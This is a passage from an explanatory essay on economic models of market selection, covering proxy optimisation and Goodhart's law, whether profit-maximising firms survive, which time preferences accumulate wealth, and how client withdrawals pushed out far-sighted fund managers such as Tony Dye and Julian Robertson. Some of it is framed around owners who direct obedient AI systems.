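Slow learning matters more to the postponer. Catalini and colleagues treat experience as a stock that people build up by doing the work and can't expand at short notice by putting in more hours. In year 50 the postponer has two and a half times as much capital as the giver but no practice at helping customers, while the giver has had fifty years of it.

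### When the measure replaces the goal

A principal that doesn't want to wait for results can have its AI maximise a proxy for them, such as a customer satisfaction score. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when this does harm. In his model, people value several features of the world, resources are limited, and the proxy covers only some of the features. Maximising the proxy then drives the other features to their lowest possible levels, because any resources still devoted to them could go towards the proxy instead.

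In one example, people value happiness and beauty equally but can measure only happiness. If they start with 3 units of each and maximise happiness, they end up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. But if they start with 2 units of each, the same policy raises the total from 4 to 4.25. (The best they could do with their resources is about 6.6.) Neth shows that maximising a proxy eventually leaves people worse off than at the start if the proxy omits some feature and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. That condition seems plausible for many things that companies don't measure. But the result is about the long run, and the model can't be used to estimate how soon the harm arrives.

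The harm also depends on the kind of error in the measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a measured score as the true goal plus an error, and examine what happens to the goal when the score is extremely high. If the goal and the error follow independent bell curves with variances of 4 and 1 respectively, about four fifths of a very high score is real achievement, so pushing the score up still helps.

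If the error is occasionally enormous, and large errors tend to occur where the real result is poor, the expected result shrinks towards zero as the required score rises. In one version of their model, doubling the required score cuts the expected result to a quarter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises related findings that a proxy remains useful if the goal produces more extreme values than the error does.

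Neth's most practical remedy is to stop when things get worse and look for a better proxy. Someone has to notice the decline, which is difficult if the damage appears late. An obedient AI would help, since it tries to serve what its owner meant by the score and would report a problem it noticed. But the owner might still keep the old score if changing it meant a bad year.

None of this gives organisations with measurable goals an advantage in growth. A school that raises its test scores doesn't get bigger unless someone pays it for the scores. Profit is unusual because it is both a measure and money that can fund further growth. A profit-seeking firm can therefore keep growing while it damages many things that its accounts leave out. Proxy failure helps explain why a world full of such firms could be bad, but not how they would become so common.

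### The claim that survives

Only the part of the claim about spending holds up. Among owners who have obedient AI and earn similar returns, those who regularly spend part of their income on things that don't pay for themselves and can't wait will lose share to those who don't. If this spending slows the growth of an owner's capital by 2 percentage points a year, that capital halves relative to a non-spender's about every 37 years.

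The twenty-year firm avoids this if it can do all its good in year twenty and still wants to then, but not if its customers need safe products and honest advice in the meantime and won't pay extra for them. Short-sighted owners can win only if something raises their returns or brings them money from outside, for example if investors withdraw from any firm that has a bad year.

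## Models of whether markets weed out firms that do not maximise profit

The giver in the four-principal example spent 3 percentage points of its return on its customers and still grew 7% a year. Many economists would expect such a firm to do worse. According to the *market-selection hypothesis*, competition removes firms that don't maximise profit and traders who don't predict well. If this is right, the twenty-year firm will eventually close, rather than only lose share to the profit firm.

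### Survival without intention

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that nobody can follow the instruction to maximise profit when the future is uncertain. Each plan has a range of possible results, and if one plan has a higher average profit but also a bigger possible loss than another, neither is simply the maximum. He therefore looked at what happens to firms instead of what they intend. Only the firms that make profits survive, whatever their reasoning.

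He compared firms to travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. If only one road has petrol stations, an economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving, even though no driver chose that road for its petrol. Similarly, if wages rise and no employer changes the size of its workforce, firms that already use few workers per machine will have lower costs than their rivals and survive more often. The average number of workers per machine will then fall without any firm changing how it operates.

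This test is fairly lenient, because a firm only has to make a positive profit and beat its actual rivals, which may be imperfect too. The twenty-year firm could pass if its competitors waste as much on executive jets as it spends on its customers.

Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are even again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. The survival of a firm with an unusual purpose for a century is therefore weak evidence that markets tolerate such purposes, unless we know how many similar firms started out.

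Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may assume firms maximise profit, whatever managers believe they are doing. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes his reasoning, which is that a business will prosper and expand if it happens to act as an informed profit maximiser would. Any other business, he wrote, will tend to lose resources and can survive only with money from outside.

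Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that comparisons with biology leave out why firms compete. Animals compete because they have more offspring than can survive, but people start firms because they hope to profit. A theory that ignores motives therefore can't take competition for granted. Tjalling Koopmans, whom Blume and Easley quote, argued that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should model selection itself, because it leads to maximisation only in some circumstances.

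### What selection for profit requires

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Sidney Winter set out to specify when markets weed out firms that do not maximise profit. He developed the idea in a 1971 paper and then, with Richard Nelson, in a 1982 book. In their account, the firms with the most profitable routines have the most to reinvest, so they grow fastest and come to dominate the market.

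Markets weed out firms that do not maximise profit only if profit leads to growth, firms keep their routines, and new firms with other aims do not keep arriving. The AI agents in *Interactive Alignment* do not meet the second condition, because they can revise their principles each round. On the third, a modest flow of newcomers can offset quite strong selection. Suppose profit firms grow 9% a year and twenty-year firms 5%, as in the earlier arithmetic, but each year idealistic founders start new twenty-year firms that hold 1% of all resources. The twenty-year firms' share then settles at about 27% instead of falling to zero.

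Nelson and Winter also noticed that the most profitable routine can change as market conditions change. A growing firm affects prices, and a routine that worked well when few firms used it may do badly once many do.

### Beating a rival by earning less

In a small market, a firm can get ahead of its rivals by giving up profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, considered a firm that reduces its own profit in a way that hurts its rivals more. The firm is less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but still more likely to survive than its rivals.

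*Mixed motives in a Cournot game* (Riechmann, 2006) contains a version of this. In a Cournot game, firms choose how much to make and the price adjusts until everything sells. Suppose two firms, Ash and Birch, make the same product. The price in dollars is 36 minus their total output, and making *q* units costs *q*²/2 dollars.

| Situation | Ash's output | Birch's output | Price | Ash's profit | Birch's profit |
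|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 9 | 9 | 18 | 121.5 | 121.5 |
| Ash expands | 12 | 9 | 15 | 108 | 94.5 |
| Birch makes its best reply | 12 | 8 | 16 | 120 | 96 |
| Birch copies Ash | 12 | 12 | 12 | 72 | 72 |

When Ash expands, its profit falls by 13.5 and Birch's falls by 27, because both firms get a lower price but only Ash sells more. Birch's best reply is to cut its output to 8. Ash then earns almost as much as it did at the start and 25% more than Birch. Birch could catch up by copying Ash, but its profit would fall from 96 to 72, so a Birch that maximises profit continues to earn less than Ash. If both firms fund their growth from their own profits, Ash grows faster.

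Selection here favours firms that act to raise their profit relative to their competitors'. A firm might do this because it pays its managers for beating competitors. It might also behave this way without intending to. Riechmann cites work showing that firms that simply copy each other's output end up acting as if relative profit were their goal.

The result depends on market power. A wheat farmer who grows more than is profitable doesn't move the world price, so he lowers only his own profit. The number of competitors also matters. Schaffer showed in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* that selection in a finite population favours players who lower their competitors' payoffs as well as raise their own.

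Ash's behaviour also benefits customers, who pay $16 instead of $18. A firm that aimed to supply as many people as cheaply as possible might do the same thing and win. But a purpose gives a firm this advantage only if it makes the firm sell more. If the twenty-year firm spends its money on safety tests, its rivals can keep charging the same price.

Ash also has to compete for capital with firms in other industries. In a model by Dixon (2000), capital markets force firms to earn average profits in the long run, which pushes them towards collusion. Ash and Birch would earn 129.6 each if they agreed to make only 7.2 units each. When Ash fights and Birch gives way, they average 108, so investors who can choose among many industries might leave both. *Axelrod Meets Cournot*, by Dixon, Wallis and Moss, reports a tournament among simple rules for setting output in two-firm markets. A rule close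 to profit maximisation won, but there were strong forces towards collusion when successful rules could spread through the population. Selection between direct rivals can therefore favour a different trait from selection across a whole economy.

### Why maximising payouts ends in failure

Friedman's conclusion can also fail when no firm tries to hurt a rival. Dutta and Radner (1999) proved in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* that, in their model, a firm that maximises profit is certain to go bankrupt, while some firms with other aims may last forever.

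The firm in their model earns an uncertain amount each year, pays some money out and keeps the rest as capital. If its capital runs out, it closes. By "profit" they mean the expected value today of all future payouts, because investors gain nothing from money the firm never pays out. They also assume diminishing returns, so an extra dollar of capital adds less to expected earnings than it would earn in interest.

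Extra capital protects the firm against losses, but each additional dollar protects it less than the one before. At some point investors would rather have the next dollar now than leave it in the firm. The best policy for them is therefore to set a ceiling on the firm's capital, paying out nothing below it and everything above it. But a firm that never holds more than a fixed amount will eventually have a run of bad luck long enough to wipe out its capital.

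A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can instead keep building up capital until even very bad luck is unlikely to ruin it. If it earns *m* a year on average with variance *s*, pays out a steady *w* that is less than *m*, and starts with capital *y*, then

chance of never failing = 1 − e^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*).

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $30 million, and the interest rate is 5%. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, the ceiling on a profit-maximising firm's capital is about $120 million, and a firm that starts at that ceiling lasts 48 years on average. A firm that starts with the same capital but pays out a steady $8 million a year has a 41% chance of never failing, and one that pays out $5 million a year has a 74% chance.

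This safety costs investors money. The profit-maximiser's payouts are worth $200 million today, compared with $126 million for the firm that pays out $8 million a year. If that firm pays out $5 million a year instead, its payouts are worth $88 million, less than the capital it started with.

Firms that do not maximise profit can still find investors if some firms are more productive than others. The least productive firm that gets funding must offer investors all it can. A more productive firm can match that offer and use the rest of its earnings as it likes, for instance to build up capital. New profit-maximisers may keep entering, but each eventually fails, while the firms that last forever grow in number. After a long time, almost no existing firms maximise profit.

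The time this takes depends heavily on the firm's risk and its owners' patience. With a standard deviation of $10 million instead of $30 million, the profit-maximiser would last more than 600 years on average, which is far too long to matter here. If the owners of the riskier firm discounted the future at 1% a year instead of 5%, their ceiling would be about $264 million and the firm would last about 1,550 years on average. In this model, firms with far-sighted owners last longer even when the owners only want payouts.

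Dutta and Radner mention two threats to cautious firms. Someone might take over a firm that holds a lot of spare capital and pay the money out, although this may not be worthwhile if the takeover is costly. And if everyone could instantly copy the most productive firm, investors would have no reason to fund one that doesn't maximise profit. Any delay in copying preserves their result, but AI might make the delay much shorter.

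Selection here favours survival, which a firm achieves by accumulating capital. But a firm's survival isn't the same as its owner's success, because the profit-maximiser's investors keep their payouts when the firm closes and can use them to start another. Dutta and Radner also cite a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which cautious firms become the vast majority while the few remaining profit-maximisers hold most of the wealth. The claim about the two firms is about who holds resources, so counting surviving firms can't settle it.

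### Growth from retained earnings

Blume and Easley studied the kind of selection that Winter had in mind. Their main model has no risk and no capital market. Each firm has one owner, who decides in every period how much income to consume and how much to reinvest in the firm.

If two owners are equally patient and the one who maximises profit keeps earning a higher return, the other's share of capital shrinks to nothing. Friedman is right in this case. But a more patient owner can make up for a less profitable firm by reinvesting more. Suppose one owner earns 10% and reinvests 93% of her revenue, while another earns 8% and reinvests 97%. The first owner's capital grows by a factor of 1.10 × 0.93, or about 1.023, and the second's by 1.08 × 0.97, or about 1.048. The less profitable firm wins because its owner consumes less, so selection favours the owner who accumulates capital faster.

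Even when every owner is equally patient, the survivors may not be efficient. In one of the paper's examples, people want two goods, X and Y, in roughly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Four firms make them from the same input:

| Firm | X from one unit of input | Y from one unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| X specialist | 1 | 0.1 |
| Y specialist | 0.05 | 1 |
| Mostly X | 0.9 | 0.15 |
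| Mixed | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An efficient economy would use only the specialists. If the X specialist gets 90% of the input and the Y specialist 10%, together they make 0.905 of X and 0.19 of Y, which is more of both goods than the mostly-X firm could make. A 30:70 split likewise makes more of both goods than the mixed firm could. But when people are reluctant enough to substitute one good for the other, the specialists disappear and the two inefficient firms survive.

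This happens because firms expand after good years. When the X specialist does well, it reinvests and makes too much X, so the price of X collapses. Y is now scarce, so the Y specialist profits, expands and makes too much Y. The specialists' returns swing more widely than those of their less specialised rivals, which slows their growth. For example, a firm that doubles in size and then loses 60% ends up at 80% of its original size.

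An entrepreneur who later discovers the X specialist's method may not be able to restore efficiency. In Blume and Easley's simulations, such a newcomer fails even if it starts with a third of the economy's capital. But if the two specialists merged, they could balance their output and drive out the inefficient firms. These results undermine the idea that whoever wins must have served customers best, though they don't show that far-sighted firms do well.

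Adding a capital market doesn't necessarily help weed out firms that don't maximise profit. If all investors forecast perfectly, inefficient firms never get funding, so there are none to weed out. If some investors make mistakes, a firm that doesn't maximise profit can survive as long as its investors have money. Friedman treated such outside money as an exception, but here it can last indefinitely. In one example, an investor whose forecasts would be right if everyone else forecast correctly takes over the market only if he starts with more than about 99.94% of the wealth.

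Selection can also be too strong. *How Darwinian Should an Economy Be?* describes a model in which stronger selection helps an economy respond to shocks, but also removes firms that do badly now and would do well under different conditions. When conditions change, the economy has few such firms left and takes longer to produce them again.

### How a far-sighted firm could persist

A firm earns *economic rent* when it makes more than it needs to attract the capital it uses. An unusually good location, for example, could give the twenty-year firm the extra return that the giver needed to keep up with the accumulator. Rents can therefore pay for a hard-to-measure purpose as long as competitors can't copy what produces them.

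Private ownership protects a firm's purpose, because nobody can take over the firm against its owner's will or force it to pay out more, but it doesn't fund that purpose. If the firm earned no more than its rivals and spent part of its earnings on its customers, it would lose share to them every year, even as it grew. It would keep passing Alchian's test, which requires only a positive profit, and still become almost irrelevant to the economy.

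Loyal customers can help a firm by paying more, which raises its return, or by accepting no substitute. In Blume and Easley's main model, a firm that is the only producer of some good can't disappear, however badly its owner runs it, because the price rises without limit as output falls. Real customers usually have alternatives, and the twenty-year firm has particular trouble keeping them because they can't check for twenty years whether it has left them better off. A rival can make the same promise, charge the same price and keep the money without delivering.

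## Models of which time preferences survive

In Blume and Easley's model of firms, the less profitable firm could win because its owner reinvested more. Economists usually explain such behaviour by *time preference*, the rate at which someone values later benefits less than earlier ones. They often express it as a discount factor, so someone with a discount factor of 0.97 values a benefit next year 97% as much as the same benefit today. If competition moves wealth towards people with high discount factors, short-sighted owners should end up with a smaller share of it, and selection works in the opposite direction to the one claimed for the two firms.

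### How the most patient household ends up with the capital

Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that a society whose members discount the future at different rates would split into two classes. The thrifty would have everything they could want, and the rest would live at subsistence level. Becker (1980) proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. In his model, the most patient household owns all the capital in the long run, and everyone else lives on wages.

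A household in this model saves when the return on capital is above its rate of time preference and spends its savings when the return is below that rate. Suppose one household has a discount factor of 0.97 and another 0.95. The patient household holds its wealth steady at a return of about 3.1%, but the impatient one needs about 5.3%. If capital is scarce and earns 8%, both households save. Their saving makes capital more plentiful, so the return falls. Once it drops below 5.3%, the impatient household starts selling its capital while the patient one is still buying. By the time the return settles at 3.1%, the impatient household has sold all its capital.

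The impatient household in Becker's model still has its wages, because households there can't borrow against future pay. If they could, it would, and eventually nearly all its pay would go to creditors. Wages also give no protection in the world of *Capital in the 22nd Century*, where robots do all the work.

In such a world the return might not fall either. Suppose it stays at 10%, and each year the patient household spends 3% of its wealth and the impatient one spends 5%. Both get richer, but the impatient household's wealth halves relative to the other's every 33 years.

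### What a wrong forecast costs

Becker's households face no risk, but real owners have to make forecasts, and some are better at it than others. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied economies with complete markets, where people can bet on every possible event. They found that if the economy doesn't grow or shrink without limit, discount factors and beliefs determine who keeps any wealth in the long run, and attitudes to risk make no difference.

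Their later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), gives the formula for the case where the same gamble repeats:

survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy of the trader's beliefs from the truth.

*Relative entropy* measures how far a trader's probabilities are from the true ones. It is the average, weighted by the true probability of each outcome, of the natural log of the true probability divided by the one the trader believes. It is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually loses almost everything.

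Suppose traders bet on a fair coin once a year. Each trader spends a fixed part of her wealth and divides the rest between heads and tails according to how likely she thinks they are. An accurate trader bets half on each. A trader who thinks heads has a 60% chance wins 1.2 times as much per dollar as the accurate trader when the coin lands heads, and 0.8 times as much when it lands tails. After one head and one tail, she has 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times as much as the accurate trader, so her mistake costs her 4% every two years.

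Patience can make up for inaccurate beliefs. A trader with a discount factor of 0.97 reinvests 97% of her wealth, while one with a factor of 0.95 reinvests 95%. Over two years, this multiplies the patient trader's wealth relative to the impatient trader's by (0.97/0.95)², or about 1.0425. Since 1.0425 × 0.96 is slightly more than 1, a patient trader who believes the chance of heads is 60% still gains on an impatient trader who is exactly right.

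| Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Log of discount factor | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | −0.0513 | 0 | −0.0513 |
| 0.97 | 50% | −0.0305 | 0 | −0.0305 |
| 0.97 | 55% | −0.0305 | 0.0050 | −0.0355 |
| 0.97 | 60% | −0.0305 | 0.0204 | −0.0509 |
| 0.97 | 70% | −0.0305 | 0.0872 | −0.1176 |

The logs of the two discount factors differ by 0.021. The patient trader loses once the relative entropy of her beliefs exceeds that difference, which happens when her probability estimate rises above about 60.1%. At 70%, her wealth relative to the accurate trader's halves about every ten years.

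Patience helps only people whose forecasts are reasonably good, but a patient trader can beat one with better forecasts. If the patient trader believes heads has a 59% chance and her only rival is the accurate, impatient one, she ends up with nearly all the wealth, and the market permanently prices heads at 59%. In *Evolution of Impatience*, Levine, Modica, Weinschelbaum and colleagues (2015) consider it a problem that evolution in such models favours patient people over smart ones.

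A trader with bad forecasts can earn a higher average return than a trader with accurate ones and still lose her wealth in the long run. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a correct bet pays double. A trader who puts 60% of her money on heads and 40% on tails earns 4% per toss on average, and one who puts 90% on heads and 10% on tails earns 16%. But the bolder trader loses four fifths of her money whenever the coin lands tails. Over a long series of tosses, her wealth shrinks by about a quarter per toss, while the cautious trader's grows by 2%. Blume and Easley show that the share of wealth held by any fixed number of these bolder traders falls towards zero, contrary to other economists' argument that they survive as a group because a few of them get lucky.

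### Forecasts about the distant future

The twenty-year firm has to predict what will leave its customers better off in twenty years, which is much harder than predicting this year's sales. The survival index counts this against the firm, but it subtracts a penalty for error each time a bet pays out, so the size of the disadvantage depends on how often bets pay out. If the coin were tossed every month, the patient trader would lose to the accurate one if she put the chance of heads above about 53%. If it were tossed only once every twenty years, the advantage from her patience would build up for two decades between tosses, and she could put the chance of heads at almost 88% and still win.

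A firm with a strange theory about the distant future could therefore survive and keep growing for a long time, as long as it gets everyday matters like costs and demand right. Its customers would still be unprotected, and they may find out after twenty years that the theory was wrong.

Traders can also learn from past tosses. Suppose the patient trader starts with no idea how biased the coin is and updates her beliefs after each annual toss. Early on, she reads too much into short runs of heads or tails. On average, she is behind the accurate, impatient trader for most of the first 65 years and ahead after that. Her total losses from inaccurate beliefs grow more and more slowly, while her advantage from patience grows at a constant rate. Learning works this way only if the coin's true bias is among the possibilities she considers. Traders with more unknowns to estimate learn more slowly,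 and Blume and Easley find that among equally patient learners, the one with the most unknowns loses out.

### When the patient don't win

These results assume that markets are complete, meaning traders can bet on any outcome, but nobody can buy a contract that pays out if a firm's customers are better off in 2046. Blume and Easley give an example in which two equally patient traders invest in a single asset. One knows that the asset doubles her money each period, and the other wrongly believes it will triple his. The optimist saves more because he expects a higher return. The accurate trader has no way to bet against him, and by the tenth period she holds only about 2.5% of their combined wealth. Blume and Easley also cite a model by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which the only assets are money and one risky investment, and a trader with correct beliefs and little impatience loses everything.

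People may also save for reasons that these discount factors leave out. In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) used a common type of preference that separates how much people dislike risk from how readily they postpone spending. He found that people with wrong beliefs could survive alongside people with accurate beliefs, or even take over. A 2013 draft of the paper explains why. As a trader with wrong beliefs loses wealth, her rival's views increasingly set prices, so she sees more and more bargains. If high expected returns make her save more, the extra saving can make up for her bad investments.

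The speed of economic growth also matters. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that money early, unless extra money will still be nearly as useful to them. At 2% annual growth, the impatient trader in the coin example can't overtake an accurate, patient trader to whom an extra dollar is worth half as much each time his consumption doubles. At 20%, she can, if an extra dollar is still worth more than about 54% as much to her after her own consumption doubles. Very fast growth would therefore favour owners whose goals give them a use for almost any amount of money, which could include a charity that wants to cure every disease or an owner who wants the largest company on Earth.

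A tax that takes the same fraction of everyone's returns slows the growth of all owners' wealth but leaves the patient ahead. A tax whose rate rises with wealth can stop their share from growing. In Becker's example, capital earns 6% and the government takes 48% of the rich household's return and 12% of the poor one's. They keep 3.1% and 5.3%, and at those returns each chooses to hold its wealth steady. Insecure property has a similar effect if large fortunes attract more theft or confiscation. If a patient owner's risk of losing everything is two percentage points a year higher than her impatient rival's, she keeps almost no advantage on average.

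Owners also die, and their heirs may be less patient than they were. Suppose 3% of all wealth passes to heirs each year, and half the heirs are patient whatever their parents were like. If the discount factor is 0.97 for patient owners and 0.95 for impatient ones, patient owners end up with about 66% of wealth instead of all of it.

### Why reproduction can favour impatience

Most people aren't very patient, which may seem odd if wealth flows to patient people. Collins writes in a blog post on *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* that measured discount rates are typically above 10% a year. One explanation is that human time preferences evolved through reproduction, which rewards patience differently than saving does.

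Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, considered a gene that makes a mother give something up so that her daughter will have more when she reaches the same age. Because the daughter has a one-in-two chance of carrying the gene, it spreads only if she gains more than twice what the mother loses. Evolution should therefore produce mothers who value a benefit to a daughter one generation later half as much as the same benefit to themselves. If a generation lasts 28.9 years, as it did in Taiwan in 1906, the discount rate is ln 2 / 28.9, or about 2.4% a year. Rogers predicted that long-term interest rates, after inflation, would also be about 2%.

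A mother who saves something for herself doesn't lose half of it in this way. But a benefit that helps her survive later in life still counts for less, because she will have fewer children left to bear. Rogers used fertility data from nineteenth-century Utah to estimate that a 20-year-old woman should value a benefit that arrives when she is 40 at about 53% of its full value. The discount rate averages 3.2% a year but is close to 6% in the first few years. He concluded that young adults should be the least patient.

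Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on Rogers's paper, argued that the prediction about interest rates doesn't follow. They accepted his basic approach but objected to the mathematical form he used for people's preferences. His estimate also assumes that mothers choose to transfer something to their daughters, which needn't be the case. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) found that younger people may well be "too impatient" and older people "too patient".

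Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart published an earlier model in 1990 that left out sexual reproduction. It dealt with time preference between generations, which Collins explains in *Natural selection and saving* (2013) shows up in how much each generation saves. Like Rogers's rate, their rate looks low compared with the rates people reveal in their choices.

The risk of death is another reason to prefer benefits now. In *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, Robson and Samuelson (2008) found that if each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, evolution favours a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate. If everyone faces the same risk at the same time, as in a famine, the rate is higher. For example, if each member of a group has an independent 80% chance of surviving each year, about 64% are alive after two years. If instead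 everyone survives a good year and only 60% survive a bad one, the average survival rate is still 80%, but only 60% are alive after one good year and one bad year. Waiting to have children is therefore riskier when the danger is shared.

The halving in Rogers's model doesn't apply to saving. A dollar that an owner invests still belongs entirely to her next year, and she can leave it all to one heir or foundation. The economist Robin Hanson made this comparison in *Evolved Preferences* (1997), noting that sexual reproduction favours discounting by a factor of two per generation, while selection among investors favours the greatest possible patience. He expected patience to prevail as people find other ways to pass on information.

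### Long-term planners and patient funds

Hanson later developed this into a forecast in *Long Views Are Coming*. He argues that competition has led to planning further ahead over time. Predators plan parts of a chase, farmers learned to save grain for the winter, and organisations now make modest plans a few years ahead. If competition continues for long enough, he expects that the dominant actors will be those that care about the distant future and can plan for it. He calls this a "race to the top", because each firm or nation has its own reasons to learn to plan further ahead.

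Hanson's account also shows why this might take a very long time. Someone whose five-year plan fails may lose their career, while someone with a bad fifty-year plan can retire before anyone finds out. He suggests prediction markets as a remedy but says that people have little experience with long-term ones. Even reliable plans need an organisation to follow them, and the people in charge usually prefer quick results. One of his proposals is to free some organisations from tight human control and let selection favour those that plan best. He admits that he is wary of creating powerful organisations whose goals differ from people's, but he fears that the future will otherwise be permanently neglected.

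The essay gives no estimate of how quickly this selection would work. If the change from yearly to multi-year planning took thousands of years, the forecast is little help in predicting the first decades of advanced AI. A far-sighted firm also has to survive until its plans produce returns, and competition before then may favour something other than far-sightedness.

In a related argument for patient philanthropy, the economist Philip Trammell says that a donor who cares equally about people whenever they live may do more good by investing now and giving later, because most other donors and governments prefer to spend early and leave later needs underfunded. Patient funds would also gain influence. A fund with a discount factor of 0.99 that starts with 1% of all wealth would hold half of all wealth after about 111 years if everyone else had a discount factor of 0.95 and earned the same return.

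Like the postponer in the four-principal example, the fund might lose its aim while it waits, and it wouldn't help people who die in the meantime. A government might also confiscate the fund once it owned a tenth of the economy, long before it owned half. American law already limits this kind of saving. Private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets a year, so they behave much like the trader with a discount factor of 0.95.

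### Patience and care for others

A discount factor describes when an owner wants to spend, not who should benefit. Someone who saves for decades to buy a private island is more patient, but cares less about others, than someone who gives away everything this year because children are ill today. The mother in Rogers's model does not discount her own benefits merely because they come later, but she values a benefit to her daughter half as much as one to herself, and a benefit to her granddaughter a quarter as much.

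As with the four principals, money that an owner gives away slows the growth of her wealth as much as money she spends on herself. Among equally accurate owners, one who never spends or gives away anything therefore does best.

An owner doesn't have to be patient to save. Blume and Easley also consider traders who follow fixed rules instead of weighing the present against the future. The winner is the rule that makes its user's share of wealth grow fastest. A short-sighted owner who reinvests because his pay depends on the firm's size can therefore increase his wealth as fast as one who cares about the distant future.

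## Models in which investors and employers drive out the far-sighted

Blume and Easley's patient traders win because nobody can take their capital. But most firms and fund managers work with other people's money, which those people can move elsewhere. A firm's growth then depends both on its earnings and on how much money outsiders add or withdraw. A far-sighted manager's fund can shrink even if his investments would eventually earn more than his rivals', if clients judge him before the earnings arrive.

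### A fund that loses its clients before it is right

Suppose two funds start with $100 million each. The patient fund buys unpopular shares that return 2% a year for three years and 40% in the fourth. Its rival returns 8% every year. If clients leave their money where it is, the patient fund ends with $149 million and the rival with $136 million. Suppose instead that clients move a quarter of the patient fund's money to the rival after each of the first three years.

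| End of year | Patient fund ($ million) | Rival ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5 | 133.5 |
| 2 | 58.5 | 163.7 |
| 3 | 44.8 | 191.7 |
| 4 | 62.7 | 207.0 |

The patient manager chose the better shares but ended with less than a third as much money as the rival. He would have needed a return of about 360% in the fourth year to catch up. The clients also ended with less, $270 million in total instead of $285 million. Even if they had moved only 2% each time, the rival would have finished ahead, with $143 million to the patient fund's $140 million.

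This is selection, because neither manager changes what he does. The selection may partly reverse. Suppose that clients move a quarter of the rival's money to the patient fund after its good year, and that the same four years then repeat indefinitely. The patient fund survives, and its share of the money swings between about 14% and 38%. If clients had never moved money between the funds, it would eventually have held nearly all of it. The clients earn about 35% every four years, slightly less than if they had left all their money with the rival, because they move money into the patient fund just after its good year and take it out before the next one.

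### Why sensible clients leave

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models specialists who bet other people's money that a wrong price will correct itself. In one of its numerical examples, rescaled so that the asset is worth $100, a wave of pessimism lets the specialists buy at $90. If the pessimism deepens before it passes, the price falls to about $76. Specialists who invested everything have then lost 15%, and some of their clients withdraw money. To pay them, the specialists have to sell about 4% of their holdings at $76, just when the bet is most attractive, because the asset is certain to be worth $100 in the next period.

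The clients in this model are rational, but they can't assess the strategy, partly because specialists keep it secret, so they judge managers by results. A loss might come from bad luck, mispricing that has grown even worse, or the manager's lack of skill. If managers differ a lot in ability, it makes sense for clients to treat a loss as a sign of low ability.

Shleifer and Vishny discuss value investing, which means buying shares that are cheap relative to the company's earnings or assets. They report that it beat the American stock market over a single year only about 60% of the time, but much more reliably over five years. If each year's result were independent of the others, a value investor would have a 43% chance of trailing the market two years in a row within a five-year period. In 1990 and 1991, many value investors bought commercial bank shares as prices fell. Prices kept falling,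 clients left, and many of their funds closed before bank shares recovered.

### Value investors in the technology boom

In the late 1990s, investors bid up the shares of internet and technology companies, and managers who considered the prices absurd had to explain poor results year after year. One of them, Tony Dye, chief investment officer of the London firm Phillips & Drew, began to argue in 1995 that shares were too expensive. By 1996 he was moving large sums of clients' money into cash. By 1999, the firm's performance ranked 66th among 67 British institutional fund managers, according to The Independent's *Tony Dye* (2008). Phillips & Drew lost more than 50 British pension clients with $12 billion between 1999 and 2000, according to Institutional Investor's *UBS Asset Management is trying to overcome a legacy of poor performance*.

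On 2 March 2000, the firm's owner, the Swiss bank UBS, announced that Dye would step down (CNNfn, *UBS revamps asset arm*, 2000). The Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, peaked eight days later. By July, Phillips & Drew was top of the pension fund managers' table, up from 63rd out of 67 a quarter earlier (Cope, *Phillips & Drew tops pension performance table*, 2000).

Dye's clients may have been reasonable to leave, since he had been warning of a fall for five years. A client who left in 1996 and came back in early 2000 would have done better than one who stayed throughout.

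Julian Robertson's Tiger Management, an American hedge fund firm, had a much longer record of success. In his letter closing the funds on 30 March 2000, published by CNN (2000), Robertson wrote that they had returned 31.7% a year after fees for eighteen years and grown to $21 billion. Clients had withdrawn $7.7 billion since August 1998. He complained that the only way to get good short-term results was to buy technology shares, which he thought were bound to collapse. He said he didn't know when that would happen and preferred to return the money.

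Tiger had about $6 billion left. Withdrawals account for roughly half of the decline and losses for the rest. Being early about technology shares caused only some of those losses. Tiger also lost $2 billion in 1998 on a bet against the Japanese yen (Karchmer 2000, *Tiger Management closes*). Clients who left after that may reasonably have doubted Robertson's judgement about currencies, whatever they thought of his views on the internet.

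In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) found that most hedge funds held a lot of technology stock during the boom and avoided much of the crash by selling shares that were about to fall. They think the funds knew about the bubble. A manager who knowingly buys overpriced shares to keep up with rivals is responding to an incentive. Tiger is an example of the selection effect. Of the few large funds that resisted investing heavily in technology, it had the least exposure, and it "did not survive until the bubble burst" (Brunnermeier and Nagel, quoted in Stanford GSB 2005).

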